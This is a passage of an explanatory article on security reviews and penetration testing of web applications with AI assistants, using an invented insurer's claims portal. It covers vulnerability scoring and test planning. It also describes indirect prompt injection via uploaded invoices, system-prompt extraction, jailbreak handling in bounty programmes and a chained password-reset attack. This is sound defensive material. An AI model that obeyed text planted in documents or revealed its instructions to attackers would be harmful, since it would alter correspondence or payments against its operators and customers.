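# Security review and manual penetration testing of applications with AI components

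## What is tested, and what each kind of review is for

A security review is a search for weaknesses in an application's design, code or configuration that an attacker could use. A penetration test is an authorised attack on the application, within an agreed scope, to show which weaknesses an attacker can exploit and with what effect. Organisations also run automated scans, pay bounties to outside researchers and submit to audits. People commonly call all of these "security testing", but they produce quite different evidence, so the words "security tested" on a product page mean little unless the reader knows which of them was done.

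Most of this work looks for vulnerabilities. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) uses the US National Vulnerability Database's definition of a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Confidentiality fails when someone reads data without the right to do so. Integrity fails when someone alters data or makes the system act wrongly, and availability fails when legitimate users cannot use the system. A finding is a tester's report of a weakness, with the evidence for it and a severity rating.

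### One request through a web application

Suppose a customer of an insurance company wants to look at claim 1042. The customer's browser sends the company's server a request containing the claim number and a session token. The token is a long random string that the server issued at login and that the browser returns with every later request. The server uses the token to identify the customer. It should then do a permission check, which determines whether this customer may see claim 1042, before fetching the record from the database and sending back a page.

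A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and this path crosses two of them. One lies between the browser and the server. The customer controls the browser and can edit any request before it is sent, so hiding a button on the page doesn't stop the customer from sending the request that button would make. If the customer changes 1042 to 1043 and the server checks only that someone has logged in, the customer can read another person's claim. This fault is called broken access control, and it ranks first in the 2021 edition of the Top Ten, a list of web application risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance.

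The other boundary is between the server and the database, which usually runs whatever command the server sends. If the server pastes text from a search box straight into a database command, the customer can write part of that command. Testers call this SQL injection because the commands are written in SQL.

### The claims portal and its assistant

The example from here on is an invented insurer with invented figures. It has 50,000 customers and 4,000 open claims. Customers upload about 1,000 documents a week (repair invoices, photographs and medical reports) through a claims portal. Claim files also hold names, addresses and bank details. An AI assistant summarises the documents, looks up policies, drafts emails and can propose payments.

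| Who or what | Number | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 50,000 | Own policies, claims and documents | File claims, upload documents, chat with the assistant |
| Claims handler | 80 | The 50 claims assigned to that handler | Send emails, release payments up to £1,000 |
| Payment approver | 5 | All 4,000 open claims | Release payments above £1,000 |
| Administrator | 2 | Accounts and settings, no claims | Create accounts, change roles |
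| Assistant in a customer's chat | | That customer's claims and documents | Answer questions |
| Assistant in a handler's workspace | | The open claim and its documents; policies, through a lookup tool | Draft emails, propose payments up to £5,000 |

A member of staff must confirm every email and payment before it goes out. A payment proposal includes an amount and a bank account, and the assistant may take the account number from an invoice. The lookup tool has its own database account, which can read all 50,000 customers' policies. The portal's code is supposed to restrict each lookup to the customer whose claim is open.

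In a second request, a handler opens claim 1042 and asks the assistant whether the policy covers a newly uploaded repair invoice. The portal assembles a text for the model from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the handler's question, the contents of the invoice and a description of the available tools. The model takes in all of this together and outputs either an answer for the handler or a tool call, which is a request for other software to act. Here it outputs a tool call to look up the policy. The portal runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a summary, a draft email and a proposal to pay the garage £640. The handler reads them and confirms or rejects the payment.

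The AI component includes the model, its instructions, the retrieved data and the tools, and it adds trust boundaries that a plain web request does not have. A customer who uploads an invoice, for example, writes part of the model's input. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which text in a document makes the model depart from its developer's instructions. The person who planted the text is then someone other than the person using the assistant.

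Retrieval is also a boundary. OWASP's *AI security testing* treats a search component as having failed if it returns records the user is not allowed to see, even if the model does not use them, because the data has already crossed the boundary. Tool calls need the same scrutiny. The guidance warns that a control that exists only in the system prompt will not withstand injection, so the payment software should enforce the £5,000 limit. The handler's browser is also exposed because it displays the model's output, which may contain links or page code from a customer's document.

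### Seven kinds of review

NIST's general guide, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), separates testing from examination. In testing, which includes scans and penetration tests, the tester interacts with the system and compares what it does with what it should do. Examination, which includes design reviews and code reviews, means reading documents, configurations and code.

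| Kind of review | The question | The product |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Which weaknesses does the application appear to have? | A broad, ranked list, usually without exploitation |
| Design review | Does the design put the right control at each trust boundary? | Missing or misplaced controls, with proposed changes |
| Code review | Does the code carry out those controls correctly? | Faults traced to particular lines |
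| Penetration test | What can an attacker achieve within the agreed scope? | Exploited weaknesses, with steps, evidence and effect |
| Red-team exercise | Can an attacker reach a chosen goal, and do the defenders notice? | An account of the attack and of the response to it |
| Bug bounty | What can outsiders find that the organisation missed? | Separate reports, at unpredictable times |
| Compliance audit | Does the organisation meet a written standard? | A verdict on each requirement |

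Each kind of review examines the portal's lookup tool differently. A design reviewer who sees on a diagram that the tool can read every policy will object, because an account with narrower access would make a mistake elsewhere less harmful. A code reviewer checks that the portal adds the customer's number to each lookup, on every path through the program. A penetration tester tries to obtain another customer's policy.

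An automated scanner would probably flag nothing, because scanners mostly compare a system's responses with the signatures of known weaknesses, and a response containing a stranger's policy looks normal. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a scanner can measure exposure to "surface" vulnerabilities, which exist independently of any others. Several weaknesses that a scanner rates as low risk may combine into a serious one, and most penetration tests look for such combinations.

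Examination also misses some problems. According to the same guide, source code analysis cannot reveal defects in the interfaces between components or faults that arise during installation and configuration. Testing catches some of these, but it is more intrusive and testers have limited time. The guide therefore considers testing less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, and recommends using the two together.

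Penetration testing is mostly manual, in the sense that a person chooses the next step and judges the result, whatever tools they use. Practitioners use the word this way, while Elder and colleagues reserve it for techniques that need no automated tool. Testing can be systematic, with test cases written in advance, or exploratory, with the tester devising each test based on what the last one showed. The UK government's guidance *Penetration testing* (2016) advises services to include exploratory testing to find weaknesses that more advanced attackers could exploit.

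A red-team exercise gives up breadth for realism. Its nearest equivalent in the guide by Scarfone and colleagues is covert testing, which senior management authorises without the IT staff's knowledge. It examines what damage an adversary could do and how staff respond. Covert testers work slowly to avoid detection, normally get in through the most basic weakness they can find, and leave many others undiscovered. At the portal, the goal might be to get a payment released to an account the testers control. A successful team would have shown one route to the money but little about any others. People who work on AI use "red teaming" more broadly, for almost any adversarial testing of a model, so a report of "AI red teaming" may describe something much closer to a penetration test of one component.

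Organisations usually pay security reviewers for their time, but in a bug bounty they pay for results. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers awards from $250 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistant. A report must demonstrate a security impact and be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. The top award is $30,000 for code injection and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. Researchers choose where to look, and a bounty produces no record of the parts that nobody examined, so a month without reports may mean that the application is sound or that the researchers were busy elsewhere.

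A compliance audit examines the application less directly, because the auditor checks against a standard. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle card data. Holloway and Bloomfield's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* explains that internet-facing systems must pass a scan at least once every three months, with every vulnerability that scores 4.0 or more on a ten-point severity scale resolved. The standard also calls for a penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes. If the invented insurer takes premiums by card on a system properly isolated from the claims portal, it could pass this audit without anyone examining the assistant.

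### How much the tester knows beforehand

Testing is usually called black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on whether testers start with no inside knowledge of a system, some, or all of it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) defines these terms by how much the client discloses before work starts. At the portal, a black-box tester would get a web address. A grey-box tester might get two customer accounts, a handler's account and the table of permissions above. A white-box tester would also get the source code, the architecture diagrams, the system prompt and the tool definitions.

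The terms are easy to confuse. Scarfone and colleagues use "white box" for direct analysis of source code and "gray box" for combining that analysis with tests of the finished program. They also call a test "white hat" if the IT staff know about it and "black hat" if they don't. The two distinctions are independent, so a tester can have the full source code while the staff don't know a test is under way.

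The PCI Security Standards Council says in its guidance that black-box assessments offer "very little in the way of value" for the tests its standard requires, because a tester without information may need more time and money. It says the other two kinds give more accurate and more comprehensive results. Black-box testing is meant to be realistic, since a real attacker begins with nothing, but it is only partly so. Attackers can take as long as they like, while a tester has days or weeks and may spend much of that time rediscovering what the client could have explained in an hour. Realism is an even weaker argument at the portal, where anyone who buys a policy gets an account, so a test without one simulates only attackers who haven't bought a policy. Such a test also leaves out the most obvious question, whether one customer can read another's claim, because a tester needs two accounts to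 check that safely.

For clients who want both external and internal testing, Scarfone and colleagues advise doing the external testing first, especially when the same people do both. This keeps the testers from using inside information in the test meant to imitate an outsider.

### Three borderline cases

In the PCI Security Standards Council's comparison, a penetration test requires someone to look for ways to exploit weaknesses, and its report describes how, and to what extent, an attacker could do so. A vulnerability scan already includes manual verification of what the tools report, so a supplier that runs a scanner and has an analyst remove the false alarms has done a scan, even if it sells the result as a penetration test. The time spent is another clue, because a scan takes seconds or minutes per machine and a test takes days or weeks. A buyer can look in the report for attempts,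 including failed ones, to read a record or perform an action without permission.

People have long confused vulnerability assessments with penetration tests, and official explanations do not always help. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a penetration test to a doctor's health check for things like high blood pressure. That comparison better fits a vulnerability assessment, which looks for weaknesses without trying to exploit them as a penetration test does. The overnight scan may still be worth having, as long as the buyer does not call it a penetration test or treat it as evidence about the permission checks.

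In the next case, a customer coaxes the assistant into writing something offensive in the chat box. Nobody else sees it, no data leaks and no record changes. This does not meet the definition of a vulnerability, and the large vendors' programmes mostly agree. Google (2023) put such "jailbreaks" in a user's own session out of scope for its bounty and pointed to a separate reporting channel. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that merely produce rude language. Microsoft handles content issues separately from security and classes them only as in or out of scope for investigation, with no severity rating. OWASP draws the line less sharply. It includes offensive output among the unwanted behaviours that a prompt injection test should try to provoke, with severity depending on the audience and what the operator has told them.

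The insurer may well want to know about the offensive reply, and can ask for a content test. The reply becomes a security issue when an attacker can force the words on someone else. If hidden text in an uploaded invoice inserts an insult into an email that a handler is about to send, an outsider has altered the company's correspondence, which is an integrity failure even if the insult is mild.

Opinion is more divided on the last case, in which a customer persuades the assistant to reveal its system prompt. The prompt contains no password or personal data, only guidance on tone and a few rules. Microsoft states that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. Google accepted such reports only when the extracted text held sensitive information. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI models, treats extraction as a breach of confidentiality that could expose an organisation's strategy or proprietary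 methods.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* lists this leakage among the ten main risks of applications built on language models, but argues that the disclosure itself is not the real risk. Developers should never treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and attackers can work out many of its rules by using the application. OWASP's 2026 list renames the category "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it covers any context not intended for users that an attacker can read back.

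0DIN's position is persuasive where the prompt's wording is itself a valuable trade secret, which is hard to argue for an insurer's guidance on tone. The leaked prompt is more useful as a list of things to test. For example, the prompt might say that the assistant must never propose a payment above £5,000. If the payment software enforces the same limit, the leak has revealed only the figure to the customer. But if the prompt is the only place the limit is set, the portal was already vulnerable before anyone read it.

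## Ranking vulnerabilities by exploitability and harm

A review often produces more findings than developers can fix within a few weeks, so someone has to rank them. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky et al., 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. At that rate, about half of today's list would still be open in four months, even if nothing new arrived. But MITRE, the US non-profit that keeps the public list of known vulnerabilities, published 25,068 new ones in 2022, and AI tools have since made flaws quicker to find. SecurityBrief reports a 164% rise in disclosures from Mozilla in the first quarter of 2026, which FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, attributed to AI-assisted work on the Firefox browser engine.

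Four widely used ranking schemes measure different things. CVSS rates severity. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next month. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited, and SSVC uses a few questions to arrive at a recommended action. OWASP's lists rank kinds of risk across the industry, so they cannot rank one application's findings.

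### How CVSS arrives at a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. FIRST owns the system, and the current version, 4.0, was released in November 2023. The rater starts with eleven base metrics, which describe the flaw regardless of where the software is running.

| Base metric | What the rater decides | Values |
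|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where must the attacker be? | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack Complexity | Must the attacker defeat a defence or obtain a secret specific to the target? | Low, high |
| Attack Requirements | Does the attack need conditions that may not be present, such as an unusual configuration? | None, present |
| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high |
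| User Interaction | Must another person do something, and is it routine (passive) or out of the ordinary (active)? | None, passive, active |
| Harm to the vulnerable system (three metrics) | How badly do confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer? | High, low, none |
| Harm to other systems (three metrics) | The same, for systems beyond the vulnerable one | High, low, none |

A flaw in Erlang/OTP, a platform for running server software, scores 10.0, the top of the scale. According to *Worked Examples*, a practitioner's collection of scored vulnerabilities, an attacker who can reach the software's remote login service needs no password, no unusual configuration and no help from a user to run code on the server. The collection rates all six kinds of harm as high.

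Earlier versions of CVSS used a formula to turn the answers into a score. Version 4.0 sorts the millions of possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and their judgements were used to build a table with a score for each one. The calculator looks up the group's score and adjusts it slightly for the exact answers.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score assumes the worst case for everything that depends on current threats or on the user's own environment, and that the user can then replace those assumptions. The threat metric, Exploit Maturity, records whether attackers are using the flaw, someone has published a proof of concept, or neither has been reported. A flaw that any outsider can exploit over the internet to do high harm of all three kinds to one system has a base score of 9.3. The score falls to 8.9 if there is only a proof of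 concept and to 8.1 if nothing has been reported.

The environmental metrics let an organisation change the value of any base metric to fit its own installation. For example, if only the office network can reach a server, the attack vector is no longer "network". The organisation can also state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for that system. The last group, the supplemental metrics, adds information without changing the score.

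FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using the threat and environmental metrics. But the US National Vulnerability Database supplies only the base metrics, so each organisation has to work out the rest itself.

### Predicted and recorded exploitation

Attackers may ignore a flaw that is easy to exploit, perhaps because few people run the software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) therefore estimates the probability that someone will attempt to exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days, which CVSS does not measure. EPSS combines records from many sources using each vulnerability's CVE number, its identifier on MITRE's list.

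Jacobs and colleagues built the third version using evidence of exploitation from four organisations that run worldwide networks of sensors, including intrusion detection devices and decoy servers. Over six and a half years, those sensors recorded exploitation attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. The model also received 1,477 facts about each vulnerability, such as its age, its supplier, its CVSS metrics, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published attack code. It consists of a long series of decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by those before it.

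EPSS counts an attempt as exploitation even if it fails or the targeted machine does not have the flaw. It does not measure how much harm a successful attack would do, so a flaw that scores 0.9 may hardly matter to a particular organisation. The fifth version came out on 15 June 2026. It covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, the company that produces the scores.

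The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a continually updated list of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier. Published attack code alone is not enough. Each entry has a date by which US federal civilian agencies must act. For example, CISA added the Erlang/OTP flaw on 9 June 2025 and gave agencies until 30 June.

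### From questions to an action

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees instead of a numerical score. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University developed different trees for different users, because a supplier deciding whether to write a patch needs different information from an organisation deciding when to install it.

CISA's version uses four factors. The first is the state of exploitation, which can be none known, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation. The second is whether an attacker can automate the attack. The third is whether the attacker would gain partial or total control of the software. The fourth is whether the effect on essential services and public well-being would be low, medium or high. Each of the 36 combinations leads to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule,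 and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for supervisors' attention and a faster fix, and "Act" calls for senior leaders' attention and a fix as soon as possible.

The tree leads to "Act" if attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, the attack can be automated, it would give them total control, and the effect on the public would be high. With the same answers but no known exploitation, it leads to "Attend". Anyone who disagrees can point to the answer they dispute, which is harder to do with a score of 8.3. CERT/CC continues to develop the scheme, and its *CVSS v4* page now expresses the CVSS 4.0 severity ratings as decision tables too, without the numerical scores.

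### Flaws without a CVE number

EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only published vulnerabilities, so they are of limited use after a test of custom software. The claims portal's web framework and database came from outside suppliers. If a tester finds an outdated version of either with a known flaw, the insurer can look up the flaw's EPSS score and check the catalogue. But the insurer's own developers wrote the permission checks, the password reset and the assistant's lookup tool. A new flaw in that code has no CVE number, so it has no EPSS score or catalogue entry, and their absence is no evidence that the flaw is harmless.

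The first version of EPSS used only 16 facts about a vulnerability and ran in a spreadsheet, so anyone could use it to score a flaw, even an unpublished one. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the second version centralized all data collection and scoring, which made a more accurate model possible. But this change left users unable to score unpublished flaws.

No outside data will show how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the insurer's own code, so the tester has to judge this by considering who can reach the flaw, what skill they would need and what they would gain. CVSS and SSVC still help, because the tester can apply them to any flaw.

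### Three flaws in the claims portal

Suppose a tester reports three conventional flaws, all in code that the insurer wrote.

The search box on the administrators' report screen is open to SQL injection. An administrator could use it to read or alter any record.

Garages use a public page to check whether a car is insured. The server's response also includes the customer's account reference, a random string of 12 characters. The page does not display the reference, but anyone who inspects the response can read it.

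The password reset requires an account reference and emails the customer a six-digit code that stays valid for a day. The portal accepts any number of guesses.

| Flaw | Base score | Who could use it | What they would gain | Rank by base score | Rank by exposure and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report screen | 8.6 (high) | Two administrators, or someone with their login | Every record | 1 | 2 |
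| Cover checker | 6.9 (medium) | Anyone | References that are useless alone | 2 | 3 |
| Password reset | 6.3 (medium) | Anyone who has seen a customer's reference | That customer's account | 3 | 1 |

The report screen has the highest base score because all three kinds of harm are high, although the attacker needs high privileges. Exploiting the cover checker requires no privileges but does little harm to confidentiality. The reset also requires no privileges, but its attack complexity is high because the attacker must first obtain a customer's reference. The tester rates the harm as low because it is limited to that customer.

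CVSS does not account for how many people have the required privileges, so the report screen would score the same with two administrators or two thousand. Limiting the screen to the office network would lower its score only from 8.6 to 8.5. The flaw also gives a dishonest administrator less than it seems to, because administrators can already make themselves payment approvers and read all 4,000 open claims. The reset flaw moves to the top because far more people could exploit it, including a former partner or a garage employee who has seen one of the insurer's letters, and because a customer's account contains medical reports. An insurer that protects its administrators' passwords poorly could reasonably keep the report screen first.

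The cover checker is last in this order, but it provides the account references an attacker needs to exploit the reset. An outsider could collect them by entering car registration numbers, then start guessing codes. There are a million possible codes, so each account would take about 500,000 guesses on average. At 100 guesses a second, that takes less than an hour and a half.

FIRST calls this vulnerability chaining. CVSS normally rates flaws one at a time, but an analyst can score a chain as a single attack, using the conditions for starting it and the harm at the end. This chain requires no account, no secret and no action by a user, and lets the attacker choose any customer whose reference the checker returns. The harm to confidentiality and integrity is now high, and the chain scores 9.3, which is critical, although each flaw alone was medium. In CISA's version of SSVC, if the insurer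 judged the public effect to be high, the decision would be "Attend" before any attack and "Act" once attacks began.

Cancelling each code after five wrong guesses would remove most of the risk, but not all of it. An attacker with 50,000 references could try five codes on each, making 250,000 guesses per round, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. On average, the attacker would get into one account every four rounds. The insurer should therefore repair the cover checker too, and the tester should report the chain as a separate finding so that nobody postpones the checker's repair because the leak looks minor.

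### Scores compared with actual attacks

Many organisations fix every vulnerability above a certain CVSS score. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested that policy with a case-control study, a method from medicine. Medical researchers might compare how many lung cancer patients smoked with how many similar people without cancer did. In this study, the cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks, and the suspected risk factor was a CVSS score of 6 or more. For comparison, Allodi and Massacci drew 400 random samples from the 49,599 vulnerabilities in the NVD, choosing ones that resembled the attacked vulnerabilities in the kind of harm they could do.

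In the typical sample, 5% of the vulnerabilities that scored 6 or more had a recorded attack, compared with 1.4% of those that scored less. High-scoring vulnerabilities were therefore more than three times as likely to have a recorded attack, but most had none. Of the attacked vulnerabilities, 92% scored 6 or more, but so did 76% of the others.

Allodi and Massacci also looked at 114 vulnerabilities that criminals had built into attack kits for sale, and this evidence separated the two groups better. Symantec had recorded attacks on 82% of those in the sample that scored 6 or more, compared with 20% of those that scored less. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) later presented the method as a general way to measure how much risk a policy removes.

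The study is old and predates versions 3 and 4 of CVSS. It also warns that it does not cover targeted attacks, which a general antivirus product is less likely to record. This limitation matters for the claims portal because anyone attacking the insurer's own code is targeting that company specifically.

FIRST's main reply to such criticism is that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* quotes Christopher Turner, an adviser to the NVD programme at the US standards agency NIST, as saying that relying on base metrics alone is "simply incorrect". This is a fair defence of the specification, but it does little to help organisations that receive only base scores and have no time to add the other metrics.

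NIST has also answered the complaint that the scoring formula is arbitrary. NIST (2022) compared version 3's formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found that the scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula therefore represents their opinions well, but the comparison didn't address whether these experts can tell which flaws attackers will choose.

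In the published evaluation of EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues trained the third version on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every vulnerability as of 1 December, and checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. For a rule that selects vulnerabilities, "efficiency" is the share of its selections that attackers targeted, and "coverage" is the share of all targeted vulnerabilities that it selected.

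| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of published vulnerabilities selected | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| In CISA's catalogue | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| In the attack toolkit Metasploit | About 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

To reach 82% coverage with CVSS, an organisation would have to fix every vulnerability that scored 7 or more, about 110,000 in total. With EPSS, it could reach the same coverage by fixing fewer than 14,000. No single organisation runs all the affected software, but the ratio gives an idea of how much work EPSS saves.

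EPSS's advantage is large, though the test favoured it in some ways. Its creators ran the test and compared EPSS with a base score that was never meant to predict attacks. The same sensors supplied the training data and the test results, so an attack they cannot recognise counts as no attack in both. The creators acknowledge that the sensors mostly monitor internet-facing systems, detect only what someone has written a signature for, and cannot distinguish criminals from researchers running tests. They still consider the data representative of mass exploitation.

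CISA's catalogue has low coverage partly because CISA waits for evidence it considers reliable, while the sensors count any attempt. Recorded attempts may also be rare. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited vulnerabilities never appeared in more than one in 5,000 organisations.

Empirical Security gives the newest EPSS version a score of 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. The third version scored 0.779 in 2022, but on different data, so the newest version's lower score doesn't mean the model has become worse.

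### Disagreement between raters

A ranking also depends on who does the scoring. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each from a set of eight. They chose common vulnerability types that experts had told them caused disagreement, and used CVSS 3.1, the current version at the time.

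Raters disagreed, for example, about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves code on a website and the code runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. The official guidance counts opening the page as user interaction, but only 58% of the raters agreed, and the researchers' measure of their agreement with one another was close to zero. Raters also split about 60 to 40 on Scope, a metric for whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component, for every vulnerability where the researchers examined it.

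Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again. Of these participants, 68% changed at least one severity rating, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) fell into a different severity band.

In the study by Wunder and colleagues, years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how closely people followed the official guidance, whereas a 2020 experiment by Allodi and others found that accuracy improved with experience. Participants in the Wunder study who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it.

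The study probably overstates how inconsistent scoring is in daily work. The researchers picked difficult cases and gave only short descriptions, while raters at work usually know the system and often have a colleague check the score. Two of the four vulnerabilities in the repeat test were also absent precautions or minor disclosures, which some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score. Even so, people often scored the same description differently the second time. Most participants knew that scores were inconsistent and still found CVSS useful, mainly as a common language with customers and colleagues.

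FIRST has since removed one disputed metric, Scope, and refined another, User Interaction, in CVSS 4.0, according to SC Media's *CVSS 4.0 keys in on threat intelligence metrics and OT, ICS*. Opening an ordinary page now counts as passive interaction, which should settle the argument about stored cross-site scripting.

Rating harm still takes judgement, as the portal's password reset shows. The tester rated the harm low because each attack exposes one customer. A colleague could argue that this customer loses everything in the account and rate confidentiality and integrity as high, which would raise the flaw's score from 6.3 to above 9 without any chain. CVSS also has no metric for how often an attack succeeds, so raters may disagree about one that works only some of the time. If the report gives the value chosen for each metric and a sentence of reasoning, the insurer can at least see why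 ratings differ.

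## How a security review and a manual penetration test of a web application are done

An organisation that wants both a review and a penetration test often hires one team for both, because the review speeds up the test. A reviewer who finds a suspicious line of code can tell the tester which request to try.

| Stage | What the tester decides | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and scope | Whether the permission covers every system the test will touch | Signed authorisation, agreed limits, contacts |
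| Threat modelling | Which harms to look for first | Diagram, list of threats, risks the client accepts |
| Design and code review | Which paths through the program to read | Code version, files read, suspected faults by line |
| Mapping | Whether any page or interface is still missing | Recorded requests for each kind of user |
| Testing | What to try next, and whether a response breaks a rule | Requests and responses, including tests that found nothing |
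| Proof of impact | When to stop | The least data that proves the harm, and a list of any changes made |
| Report | How severe each finding is, and which share a cause | An entry for each finding |
| Repair and retest | Whether the fault has gone or only one route to it | The original steps and variations, repeated on a named version |

The order is not strict. NIST's general guide by Scarfone and colleagues, SP 800-115, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with a loop from attack back to discovery. For example, a tester who gets into a handler's account can open a dozen previously inaccessible pages and has to map those too.

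### Permission and scope

In the UK, knowingly accessing a computer without authority is a crime, even for someone who means no harm. Testers therefore need written permission from someone entitled to give it. The insurer cannot authorise an attack on a computer that belongs to its hosting company. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory with Australian and US partner agencies, tells organisations to consult their lawyers about which systems a test can include. It also warns that testing software hosted by a supplier may disrupt the supplier's operations. For a test of the claims portal, the insurer would have to check its contracts with the hosting company, the email service and the supplier of the assistant's model.

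SP 800-115 mainly gives advice on running the engagement and has no catalogue of web tests. It recommends written rules of engagement, which set limits on the test and let the testers carry out the agreed activities without asking permission each time. The insurer's rules might give the dates, the test accounts and an emergency phone number. They might also forbid flooding the portal with traffic, deceiving staff or sending money to an outside account.

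The insurer and the testers also have to choose whether to test the live portal or a copy. A copy filled with invented customers is safer, especially for tests that alter records, but its settings may differ from the live portal's. One compromise is to do most of the testing on the copy and then repeat a few harmless checks on the live portal.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out from a design what an attacker might want and how they could get it. The team draws the parts of the application and the data that passes between them, marks the trust boundaries and considers what could go wrong at each. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

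At the boundary between the customer's browser and the portal, "tampering" might make someone think of a changed claim number. "Repudiation" might make them think of a handler who releases a payment and later blames a colleague, so the team would check that the payment log records who confirmed each payment.

OWASP's *Cornucopia* is a card game for the same purpose. On one card, a character called Chad accesses resources he shouldn't, such as documents, images, temporary files and logs, because authorisation is missing. A developer holding that card might realise that the portal could block a stranger from the claim page but still open the medical report for anyone who has its link.

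The list of threats soon grows too long for the time available. In the talk *What's New in ASVS v5*, Yardeni (2026), a member of the working group for OWASP's verification standard, sorts eleven risks to a service that issues six-digit login codes. The developers address five in the code, including guessing and the reuse of old login codes. The business accepts and documents the other six, including the risk that several copies of the service each keep their own count of wrong guesses.

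If the insurer ran its password reset that way on three servers, a limit of five guesses would allow up to fifteen. The tester does not need to spend time rediscovering this weakness, but can still argue that the insurer should not accept it for accounts that contain medical reports.

### Design and code review

A design reviewer checks whether each control is placed where it can work. The authorisation chapter of the verification standard, OWASP's *V8*, requires applications to enforce access rules in a trusted part of the system rather than in browser code that a user can alter. At its strictest level, access must also depend on the permissions of the person who made the request, even when software acts on that person's behalf. This gives a reviewer another reason to object to the lookup tool's broad database account.

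Code review has to be selective in a large application. Elder and colleagues, who tested the medical records system OpenMRS, considered it infeasible to read all of its nearly four million lines by hand. A reviewer therefore starts from a threat and follows the data. For the changed claim number, the reviewer finds where the portal takes the number from the request and reads each step until the database returns the record. Somewhere on that path, the code must compare the claim's owner with the logged-in customer.

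Several checks look adequate but are not. The code might confirm only that the user has the customer role, which all 50,000 customers have. MITRE warns that role-based controls may not protect users from others with the same role. The code might also compare the claim's owner with a customer number in the request, but the customer can change that number along with the claim number. Microsoft advises storing the user's identity in the server's session at login and using that value when fetching data.

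The reviewer then searches for every other place where the program loads a claim. A page written later, such as one that exports a claim as a PDF, may lack a check that the main page has. Code analysis tools can help find these places, but someone who knows the insurer's rules must judge which need the check.

### Mapping pages and interfaces

Before testing the running application, the tester lists the requests it accepts. To make the list, the tester logs in as each kind of user, opens the pages and submits the forms while a program called a proxy records the traffic between the browser and the server.

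A tester who only follows links can miss many of the requests that a site's pages send. In *403 Forbidden?*, El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock tested permission checks on 100 live websites. When a researcher used a site's buttons and forms, the browser sent a median of 262 different requests to the site's own servers, compared with an estimated 72 from following links alone. The tester should also ask the developers about interfaces that no page uses, such as one for an old mobile app.

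The result is a grid of requests and users. Suppose the portal accepts 60 kinds of request, and the tester tries each one as six users: a visitor who has not logged in, two customers, a handler, an approver and an administrator. At two minutes each, the 360 combinations would take 12 hours, so the tester would probably write a script for the routine ones and spend more time on requests that involve claim files or payments.

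### Turning a requirement into a test

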